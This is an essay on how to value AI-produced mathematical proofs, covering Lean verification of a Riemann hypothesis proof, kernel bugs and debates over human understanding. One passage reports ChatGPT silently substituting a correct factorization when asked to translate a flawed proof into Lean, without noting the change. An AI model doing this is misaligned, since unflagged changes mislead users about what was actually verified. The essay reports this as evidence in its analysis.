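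Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled without errors on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, a plain file containing the raw proof. Working from an export is safer because it contains only data, while Lean code can run commands on the computer that compiles it, and a hostile author could use them to tamper with the check.

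**Does the code prove that statement?** The main tool for checking this is Comparator. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user gives it a trusted "challenge" file that states the theorem with the proof left blank, a "solution" file that contains the submitted proof, and a list of the axioms the proof may use. For the Riemann proof, the community wrote a challenge file that relies only on Mathlib, and Comparator and a second, independently written tool both found that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. My `zeta` trick above would fail this comparison because its function differs from Mathlib's. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which are the axiom of choice and two rules about when Lean may treat two things as equal. An unfinished step marked `sorry` would have shown up as a fourth axiom.

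Lean can accept a false proof if its kernel, the part that checks proofs, has a bug. A bug that lets someone prove a contradiction lets them prove any statement. The usual defense is to check the proof with a second, independent kernel, but in July a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that doesn't work when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

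Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), answers in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, and the proof passed only because its author used a week-old version. So the second check did make cheating harder, though by less than one might have hoped.

The Lean developers then built con-leche, a proof checker that has itself been proved consistent. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he created it after AI models had become good at finding bugs in kernels. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Because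 a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, Breitner made a second version, con-ron, in Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm.

This is partly circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. Claude also helped to write the Riemann proof, wrote one of the checkers, and ran the checks for Sutherland and for Rubinstein. But nanoda and another checker, lean4lean, come from other people, and anyone can repeat the checks. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. For the proof to be wrong, a flaw would have to get past all of these programs. Some of the slowest runs were apparently unfinished when the communities certified the result on November 21. Maier writes that the official kernel was still checking the complete export the next morning, although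 it had already accepted every file separately. Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

The Riemann proof had no written version that could contain errors, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written version is correct, although a reader could easily assume that it does.

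Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. The correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is never negative when x ≥ −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the bad proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization without noting the change and returned code that compiled. The Lean proof was valid, but the argument they had asked it to translate was still wrong.

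Something similar happened on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so its result is weaker, and it uses a slightly different argument. The Lean version of another bound, on how pressure carries energy in the fluid, contains a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's formula, which makes the two hard to compare.

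Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code gives no reason to believe the written proof is right, and that people should review it like any other paper. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in arbitrarily complicated ways. This result covers all possible texts, so it does not show that any particular paper is too hard to translate. OpenAI described its code as formalizing "the results presented in" its paper, which some readers will have taken to include the lemmas.

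The theorem still has a valid proof in Lean, so it meets the proof criterion even though the written proof takes a different route. But Lean's check does not cover the written version, so it gives no guarantee to someone who learns the subject from that version or uses its lemma with m + 4 derivatives in another problem.

### A readable proof that failed

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another attempt on the same problem, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that Masullo wrote it without AI and that Vakil had planned to release it a year later. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

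Masullo's 940-page proof at least looked like the kind that mathematicians are used to. A specialist could work through it, ask him about a step, and follow what he was trying to do. The prose that Alpöge decided not to publish was about 60,000 pages long. He admitted a few days after giving his original figure of 250,000 that it was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

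Then about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. That may sound worse than it is, because a statement can be false for a small reason. For example, "Every prime is odd" is false, but adding "except 2" repairs it. Some of the errors may also have come from the translation, because an AI system can easily change the meaning of a text.

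The more serious discovery was that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Robin's inequality shows why this invalidates the proof. A long paper could prove many true things about divisors, remark on page 600 that σ(n) is below Robin's bound for all n above 5,040, and deduce the Riemann hypothesis on page 940. Even if every deduction after page 600 were correct, the paper would have assumed what it set out to prove, because the remark on page 600 is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

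This was not a fair contest between human and machine, because Masullo's draft came out early and, as Mowshowitz notes, Masullo considered it far from ready. Still, the case shows that a proof can be readable and wrong, and that a gap containing the entire problem can be hard to see in 940 pages of prose. It also shows that the proof criterion can be useful without AI replacing mathematicians. Masullo learned within days where his argument breaks, which a journal's referees might have taken years to tell him.

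### Which correct results are worth having

A correct proof of a new result is easy to produce if any result will do. For example, 48,213 + 7 = 48,220 is a theorem that possibly nobody has written down before, and a computer could quickly print a billion more like it. If each of these is a contribution to mathematics, then making a contribution is no longer much of an achievement.

A defender can say that each sum is a contribution, but a negligible one. This is consistent, but the criterion then determines only whether something is a contribution, not whether we should care about it. The defender can also restrict the criterion to open problems, which excludes the sum of 48,213 and 7. That restriction gives sensible answers in several cases. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Even so, Buzzard said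 that we learn nothing about mathematics from the achievement, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People already knew that the theorem was true. Any fame the Riemann proof has comes from one of its roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

Open questions are as easy to produce as theorems. For example, nobody has proved what the last digit of the 10^50th prime is. The question is precise, so it's an open problem in the strict sense, but I can't think of anyone who would be glad to know the answer. If an open problem is worth solving, it must be for some other reason, such as how much follows from the answer or how long good mathematicians have tried and failed to find it.

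These two measures can disagree, as they do for the zeta function. OpenAI's October result showed that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line where the Riemann hypothesis puts them all. Aaronson thinks this weaker theorem already had most of the hypothesis's implications for number theory. If we judge only by consequences, then much of the value arrived six weeks before Alpöge's November proof. But the full hypothesis still gives more. It limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10^100 to roughly 10^50, while the October theorem limits it to roughly 10^87.5. Robin's inequality and Schoenfeld's bound also need the full hypothesis. Alpöge's proof is far ahead if we judge by how long people had tried.

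The issue has become practical because AI makes it easy to produce correct theorems. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Its founder, Jared Lichtman, invites people to imagine the next trillion lines. Avigad and colleagues favor large-scale formalization in principle, but they warn that a hasty version would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Every line of a hasty version could be correct, so correctness alone can't distinguish it from a good one.

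Even the official statement of a famous prize problem may not quite match what people want to know. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which relies on an outside force, seems to qualify for the $1 million, but only through what Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls a controversial loophole. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the official statement, but mathematicians had to explain that they had mainly wanted to know what a fluid does without an outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster took up that question in their November paper, with a proof that Torres describes as readable but incomplete.

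## The view that human understanding is what counts

If human understanding is what counts, the Riemann proof added little to mathematics on the day it came out, and it adds more as people learn why the hypothesis is true. *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the topologist William Thurston, makes the best-known case for this view.

Thurston thought that asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that progress consists of proving them. He asked instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He wrote that people who are new to computers might print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they have no use for it, because they had wanted to understand the primes. He saw the same wish behind the controversy over the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different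 colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the critics had little doubt that the theorem was true, but still wanted a proof that a person could understand.

### What Thurston was answering

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn published an article about mathematics that is put forward before it is proved. They wanted to separate speculation from proof and to recognize each as a distinct role. One of their examples was Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces. They thought he had given inspiring hints but not enough proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context, in which Thurston was defending his own record as well as a philosophy.

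In his defense, Thurston compared two episodes in his career. The first concerned foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. As a young man he quickly proved several major theorems about them, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought interesting questions remained. He blamed the decline on his papers, which relied on background few readers had, and on the system of credit, which gave newcomers little reason to enter a field where someone else was proving all the theorems.

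Thurston did things differently with three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that each of them can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and had proved this for a large class. He wrote notes on his ways of thinking and mailed them to about 1,200 people, lectured widely, and left others room to find their own proofs, rather than rushing his into print. The subject flourished. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2003 by a very different route, as Thurston had expected somebody would.

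One man's memories of two episodes involving himself are weak evidence, and the fields may have differed in other ways, but the mechanism is plausible. David Bessis gives a small example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. An AI system that proves a field's main theorems in a form few people can read could have the same effect on a larger scale.

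In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but were not persuaded. They thought it described the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students, and they complained that it steered the discussion away from reliability, including what they called "truth in advertising" in published research. This is a fair complaint about a view that makes understanding the only measure, since a false argument can feel illuminating. Thurston insisted, though, that he wasn't asking for a lower standard of proof. He also accepted that people sometimes want a proven result just to cite it, without learning the proof, a need the proof criterion serves best.

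Mathematicians still often quote Thurston's essay, and Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor object to how they use it. Their paper *As Thurston Says* reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable, so quoting a famous mathematician doesn't establish what mathematics is for. Thurston's view has to be judged by his arguments, which depend on what "understanding" means.

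### Two proofs about odd numbers

The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. Here are two proofs that the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

The first proof uses induction, which shows that a claim holds for 1 and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². Suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for every n.

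The second proof is a picture of a growing square:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each group after the 1 is an L-shaped border that turns a square into the next larger one. A border for a square with side k needs k numbers down one side, k along the other and one in the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number. So adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number.

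Both arguments prove the theorem, but the picture gives a reader more to work with. To use induction, you must already suspect that the answer is n². The picture leads you to the answer. It also answers questions nobody has asked yet:

- What is 7 + 9 + 11? These are the three borders that take a square of side 3 to a square of side 6, so the sum is 36 − 9 = 27.
- Can two squares add up to a third? A border of 9 turns a square of side 4 into one of side 5, and 9 is itself a square, so 4² + 3² = 5². Every odd square is the size of some border, so there are infinitely many such examples, including 12² + 5² = 13².
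- What happens with cubes? We can wrap a cube of side k in a shell to make a cube of side k + 1. The shell needs 3k² + 3k + 1 small cubes, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³.

How much a proof explains depends partly on who is reading it. Somebody fluent in algebra will also see the border in the induction proof, in the equation n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². When Thurston lectured on his three-dimensional spaces, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse.

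### Understanding as a set of abilities

Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a way to make this precise in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), which treats understanding as a collection of abilities. To explain understanding, we have to explain what a person can do when reasoning about mathematics. On this account, a person who understands the odd-number theorem can, for example, find the sum without being told the formula, start the sum at 7 instead of 1, or carry the idea over to cubes. A person who can recite the induction proof but do none of these things understands the theorem less.

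Treating understanding as a set of abilities has practical advantages, because abilities come in degrees and good exams can test them. It also explains why a feeling of understanding is not enough.

An example from Kevin Buzzard, which Avigad (2023) quotes in *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, shows how much ability can add to knowing a definition. A group is a set of things that we can combine and undo according to a few rules. Suppose every member of a group is a power of one member x, and x⁵ and x⁸ both equal 1, the member that changes nothing. How large is the group? Buzzard expects that a student who has just learned the definition can say nothing, while a mathematician who knows the same definition sees at once that the group has only one member. This is because x³ = x⁸/x⁵ = 1, so x² = x⁵/x³ = 1, and so x = x³/x² = 1.

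Avigad uses results that rely heavily on computers to test what mathematicians mean by understanding. One of them concerns Keller's conjecture. If we cover a floor with equal square tiles, two of them must share a whole edge. Ott-Heinrich Keller guessed in 1930 that something similar holds for cubes in every dimension, and by 2002 mathematicians knew that he was right up to dimension 6 and wrong from dimension 8 onward. For dimension 7, earlier work had reduced the question to whether a network with 12⁷ nodes, about 36 million, contains a certain pattern. A team that included Marijn Heule and John Mackey used a program to show that it doesn't, so the conjecture holds in dimension 7.

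A reader of that proof learns that 7 is the highest dimension in which Keller's conjecture holds, but not what is special about 7. Along the way, though, people learned how to turn a question about cubes into one about networks and how to use symmetry to make the search small enough to finish. Avigad treats such results as providing a computational kind of understanding, different from the conceptual kind that mathematicians usually prize.

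### What makes a proof explanatory

Other philosophers start from the proof instead of the reader. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that when we change that thing, we can see how the theorem changes with it. The growing square meets this condition. If we replace the square with a cube, the border becomes a shell and the odd numbers become 1, 7, 19 and 37.

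In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) distinguish verifying a proof, which means checking that each step follows, from understanding it, which means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. The picture proof's plan is to build the square one border at a time, while the induction proof's plan is to check that a formula still holds at each step, which leaves out where the formula came from.

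Their account supports a more precise verdict on the Riemann proof than "nobody understood it." On the day of the release, programs had verified the steps and no person had read them all. But people had a rough version of the plan from the start, because Alpöge's four-page note sketched it: find a substitute for the repeated roots in Stepanov's method. Avigad's account and Hamami and Morris's both allow for partial understanding, so under either one the proof's contribution began small and can grow.

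People who hold this view also count more kinds of work as contributions than the proof criterion allows. Somebody who finds a clearer proof of an old theorem, or a better way to teach it, gives people new abilities without proving a new theorem. Thurston welcomed this. He compared mathematics to soccer, where one or two players score the goals but we judge the whole team, and he thought mathematicians slowed the subject down by giving credit mainly for theorems.

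### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and Peter Scholze were among them. By September 16 more than 7,200 people had signed it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

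Much like Tao in his essay, the medallists start from the fact that solving a famous problem used to bring new ideas that eventually reached the textbooks. They write that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. AI companies instead treat problems as benchmarks, and the medallists fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

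Problems are a tool for understanding because people learn by working on them, and a proxy for it because a solution used to be a sign that somebody had learned something. An AI solution can undermine both roles, since perhaps nobody struggled with the problem, and the solution is no longer a sign that anyone has a new idea. The proxy was never perfect, as the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem shows, but such failures were rare enough for mathematicians to treat them as special cases.

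The claim about fertile ground is harder to assess, because the declaration gives no example of a field that AI has ruined. Thurston's experience with foliations shows how it could happen, though in that case a human did the damage by proving theorems too fast and explaining them too little. The medallists accept that AI could also speed up real understanding, and they think the outcome depends largely on decisions by the people who control the technology.

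Scholze had already said something similar when he endorsed the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement by mathematicians who want to protect the subject's values as AI spreads. "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics," he says in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. He compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years to grow. He doesn't want AI to educate his children, so he thinks about his mathematical ideas without it and mostly avoids reading text it generates.

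### Theorems as residue

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, makes the most radical version of the argument in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Collas holds that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples its "residue". We can count theorems, and any trained mathematician can reproduce them, but each reader has to rebuild understanding from scratch. Universities and governments never worked out how to pay for understanding, so they paid for publications. AI is now driving the effort of producing the residue toward zero, which Collas thinks makes it obvious that understanding was always the scarce part.

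Collas's example is OpenAI's announcement in August that its models had solved ten old problems for roughly $2,000 each. He praises the company for supplying Lean proofs and refusing to claim human authorship. But he asks how many failed attempts the figure leaves out, and notes that the manuscript names no one a reader could write to. He is also unimpressed by counterexamples on their own. He compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, which doesn't tell anyone where to look next. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture interested him mainly because people went on to ask what it revealed about the original statement.

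Collas calls theorems "residue", but he also describes them as the means by which one person's capacity to think reaches another. This supports the case for AI proofs, because if every reader must rebuild the understanding anyway, a machine's proof might prompt that rebuilding as well as a person's. This happened in the winter of 2025–26, when Ravi Vakil and his colleagues asked a system built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of a question about how spheres fit inside certain spaces. The proof "made clear a structure that was not obvious at the time", Vakil says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, and it showed the group how a much more general argument should go.

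So the understanding criterion doesn't exclude AI proofs. Whether a proof meets it depends on what people can now do that they couldn't do before. In the same article, Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worries that mathematicians who rely on such tools may lose their direct experience of understanding, and an example like Vakil's can't settle that concern.

### Gowers and Nguyen on the declaration

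Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but refused to sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and value problems as a means. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

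He does accept that problems teach people. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, and to make it easier he looked only at neighboring cubes. He wanted to know why the difference between them is never itself a cube. The differences are the shells from the cube example above:

```
1    8    27    64    125
   7    19    37    61
     12    18    24
        6     6
```

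He noticed that the second row of differences goes up by the same amount each time. He also noticed that if you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you always reach a row where every number is n!, which is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes. This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood the topic much better when his teachers reached it.

Gowers did not know that Leonhard Euler had solved the problem for cubes more than 200 years before. So a problem can keep its value as a tool after someone has solved it, even if the solver is a machine. It may matter, though, that Gowers didn't know. Research mathematicians do know when a problem has been solved, and fewer will spend years on it.

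Gowers's objection weakens the declaration's claim to speak for all mathematicians, but it leaves much of the argument intact. A problem-solver in his sense wants to solve problems, and an AI solution may not satisfy that desire. Gowers also suspects that most signatories care less about any individual's understanding than about mathematicians' collective understanding, which a field can need even if some of its members mainly want solutions.

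Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, he argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and then computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no single person can fully absorb it. He thinks AI proofs are one more step, and that it may "take a village of mathematicians" to interpret them.

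Nguyen is right that understanding is often spread over many people. Buzzard wrote in 2019 that he could name experts on separate parts of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but was not sure that anyone alive could answer questions on all of it. But in those cases somebody understood each part. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, nobody had understood some parts of it, so people did not yet understand the whole proof even collectively. The history that Nguyen cites supports the hope that they will, but does not show that understanding is unnecessary.

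Nguyen also makes a stronger claim, that understanding is partly a luxury. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem. Today anyone can read their position from a satellite receiver without knowing how it works, and nobody misses the old problem. The comparison fits an engineer who needs a bound on the number of primes. It fits less well for people who study primes to learn why they behave as they do, because they want an explanation. Thurston's table of 10,000 primes was accurate and convenient, but it didn't provide one.

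M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. Departments count papers and citations, he writes in the second of the two responses, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. It would be strange for mathematicians to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This means that mathematicians were neglecting understanding before AI arrived, but it doesn't refute the understanding criterion.

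### Whether only human understanding counts

Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to understand them. When Thurston stressed that mathematics is for *people*, no machine was a serious candidate for understanding it. In 2020 Buzzard could still argue that computers were bad at finding new proofs because a computer's idea of a group is just a copy of the definition. AI systems now find new proofs of very hard theorems, so they have either acquired something like a mathematician's intuitions or managed without them. Amit Sahai (2026) favors the first explanation in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, where he writes that he has seen AI systems produce beautiful new ideas and not merely long calculations.

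If understanding is a set of abilities, it is hard to deny that AI systems have some of it. One can reply that abilities aren't enough. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) defines mathematical understanding as an intellectual grasp of connected ideas that is always an understanding *of* something, "rather than merely the existence of coherently organized information". A Lean file has no understanding by this definition, however well organized it is. Whether an AI model has any depends on whether anything in it amounts to such a grasp, and mathematics can't settle that.

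Collas avoids the problem by saying at the outset that he means human understanding, and he leaves machine understanding as a real question for another essay. This is reasonable, but it makes the restriction to people an assumption. Suppose five AI systems completely understood the Riemann proof, by whatever test we like, and no person did. Mathematicians already count a theorem as understood when only five specialists can follow it, so it is unclear why five AI systems wouldn't be enough.

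One answer is that specialists can teach other people. Machines may be able to as well, in which case their understanding is valuable because it leads to ours. The other answer, which Thurston and Scholze hold, is that mathematics exists for people, just as learning a language is for the learner, and another speaker's fluency is no substitute. This is a claim about what matters, so no improvement in AI could refute it. Someone who values mathematical truth for its own sake, as Nguyen partly does, can reject it without being wrong about mathematics. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) leaves room for both positions by granting that results too long and complex for people to understand might still be logically important.

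If human understanding is what counts, mathematics also can't advance faster than people can learn from new proofs, even if a thousand appear each day. Sahai remembers fellow students who could follow the ideas in their courses, only more slowly than the best in the class, and who mostly gave up on research. He expects every mathematician to learn how that feels.

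## The view that new methods and concepts are what counts

Under the tool-building criterion, a solution's value lies in the methods and concepts it gives people working on other problems. This overlaps with the understanding criterion, since people usually need to understand a method before they can adapt it. But a clear proof can be of no use for anything else, and mathematicians often rely on powerful techniques whose proofs they have never read.

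The criterion helps explain why mathematicians care about problems that look pointless. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss told a friend that Fermat's Last Theorem held little interest for him, because he could easily make up many such statements that nobody could prove or refute. Very little follows from the theorem itself, but attempts to prove it have changed number theory twice.

### Rav's all-knowing computer

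Yehuda Rav gives the best-known philosophical defense of this view in *Why do we prove theorems?* (1999). He argues that proofs hold most of our mathematical knowledge, that theorems are mainly tags for finding our way around it, and that people don't prove theorems mainly to establish that they are true. In his view, even a wrong proof can be a source of new concepts and theories.

Rav imagines a computer called PYTHIAGORA that can tell us at once whether any conjecture is true. Michael de Villiers (2003), in *הוכחה* (Hebrew for "proof"), retells the story for teachers and, following Rav, firmly denies that such a machine would put an end to proofs. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was still unproved when Rav wrote, but attempts to prove it had already produced important new theories. If PYTHIAGORA had answered "true" in 1800, nobody would have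 learned those theories from the answer.

Mathematicians also re-prove theorems that have already been proved. M-Phi's *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* (2013) points out that this would be strange if they only wanted to know which theorems are true. Gauss found eight proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by primes. He kept looking because he wanted a proof that would also work for cubes and fourth powers, not because he doubted the first one.

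AI systems differ from PYTHIAGORA because they supply proofs as well as answers. Whether that satisfies Rav depends on the proof. He distinguishes proofs from derivations, the step-by-step formal objects that logicians study, and a 17-million-line Lean file looks much more like a derivation. It may still contain methods, but somebody has to extract them.

### Erdős's coin flips

The clearest example of a proof that matters for its method comes from *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written around 2000, in which Gowers defends problem-solvers against the charge that their results don't add up to anything. His main example is Ramsey's theorem. If every pair of points in a large enough set is joined by a red or blue line, there must be k points whose connecting lines all have the same color. The smallest number of points that guarantees this is R(k).

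In 1947 Paul Erdős proved a lower bound for R(k) by considering random colorings. Suppose we flip a coin to give each line between 100 points one of two colors. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten of the points. Ten points have 45 lines between them, so the chance that all 45 are the same color is 2/2^45, or one in about 17.6 trillion. On average, then, a random coloring contains about 0.98 single-colored groups of ten. If every coloring contained at least one such group, the average couldn't be below 1. So some coloring has none, which proves that R(10) is more than 100 without producing that coloring.

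The same idea solves problems unrelated to colored lines. Suppose we want 10,000 strings of 300 zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least 100 places. Building them by hand would be laborious. If we instead choose every digit by flipping a coin, two strings will typically differ in about 150 places, and the chance that they differ in fewer than 100 is about two in a billion. There are about 50 million pairs, so the expected number that differ in fewer than 100 places is about 0.1. Since this is less than 1, some choice of strings has no such pair.

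Gowers says that Erdős's result is famous because it introduced many people to random arguments, not because it was difficult, had many applications or settled an old question. He argues that general principles like the use of random arguments organize his field as big theorems organize others, and that people remember a proof by the two or three ideas in it.

He also used the criterion to say which open problem deserved attention. The standard upper limit on R(k) is 4^k, and he had spent many months failing to replace the 4 with anything smaller. He thought that a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique", because the old proof uses detailed information about a few points and ignores most of the rest. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe replaced the 4 with a smaller number, using a new method that they and others soon extended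 to more than two colors. This is only one successful prediction, but it suggests that experts can sometimes tell in advance which problems will lead to new tools.

### What came out of Fermat's Last Theorem

The first big tool to come out of work on Fermat's Last Theorem grew from a mistake that was easy to make. The equation x² + y² = z² shows why. Using the Gaussian integers, we can factor the left side as (x + yi)(x − yi). If those two numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, then each should be a square, apart from a possible factor such as −1 or i. So we can find solutions by squaring any Gaussian integer and reading off x and y. For instance, (3 + 2i)² = 5 + 12i, and 5² + 12² = 13².

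In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a similar way, using number systems built from nth roots of 1. Joseph Liouville immediately objected that the argument requires every number in these systems to factor into primes in only one way. Ernst Kummer had already shown that this can fail in Lamé's systems. It also fails in a simpler system, the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b integers. There, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further.

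Kummer restored unique factorization by adding the factors that seemed to be missing. Suppose the only whole numbers were 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and so on, going up in fours. Then 9, 21 and 49 don't factor, because 3 and 7 aren't on the list, so 441 has two factorizations, 21 × 21 and 9 × 49. If we let 3 and 7 back in, both become 3 × 3 × 7 × 7. Kummer called his extra factors "ideal numbers", and with them he proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

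Richard Dedekind later turned ideal numbers into the modern concept of an ideal, which students learn in a first course in abstract algebra. Mathematicians went on to measure how badly unique factorization fails in each number system. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that for some systems, no finite enlargement restores unique factorization. OpenAI's model used their theory in May 2026 to place dots in the plane.

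Contrary to the usual story, historians think Kummer mainly wanted to extend Gauss's theorem about remainders to higher powers, so he might well have invented ideal numbers even if a machine had settled Fermat's Last Theorem in 1840. The second episode depended more on Fermat's problem. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, recounts how Gerhard Frey built the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ) from a hypothetical solution aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Frey proposed that this curve would violate a conjecture that every curve of its type is "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a certain highly symmetric function. Ken Ribet proved that it would. Wiles, with Richard Taylor, then proved enough of the conjecture to rule the curve out. Nobody would have looked at that curve without Fermat's problem in mind. By 2001 Taylor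 and others had extended Wiles's methods to prove the whole conjecture.

### New ideas in the AI solutions

Gowers (August 2026) says in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that AI had started to produce tools like these. The problem generalizes the card game Set. Each card has n features with three options each, and the question is how many cards we can lay out without a "set", three cards that are either all alike or all different on every feature. For decades the best upper bound was slightly better than 3ⁿ/n. The new bound was about 2.756ⁿ, smaller by a factor of more than 10^30 when n is 1,000. Gowers had never thought of trying anything like the method used, and a flurry of work followed as people found out what else it could do.

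He did not think any AI result had passed this test yet. He found that experts were often amazed at first, then decided that the approach was "actually not all that novel" and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. In May, Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) similarly reported that AI systems mostly rehashed techniques from the literature. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results so far into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and found no substantial new theory among them. All three judgments came before the October release and the Riemann proof.

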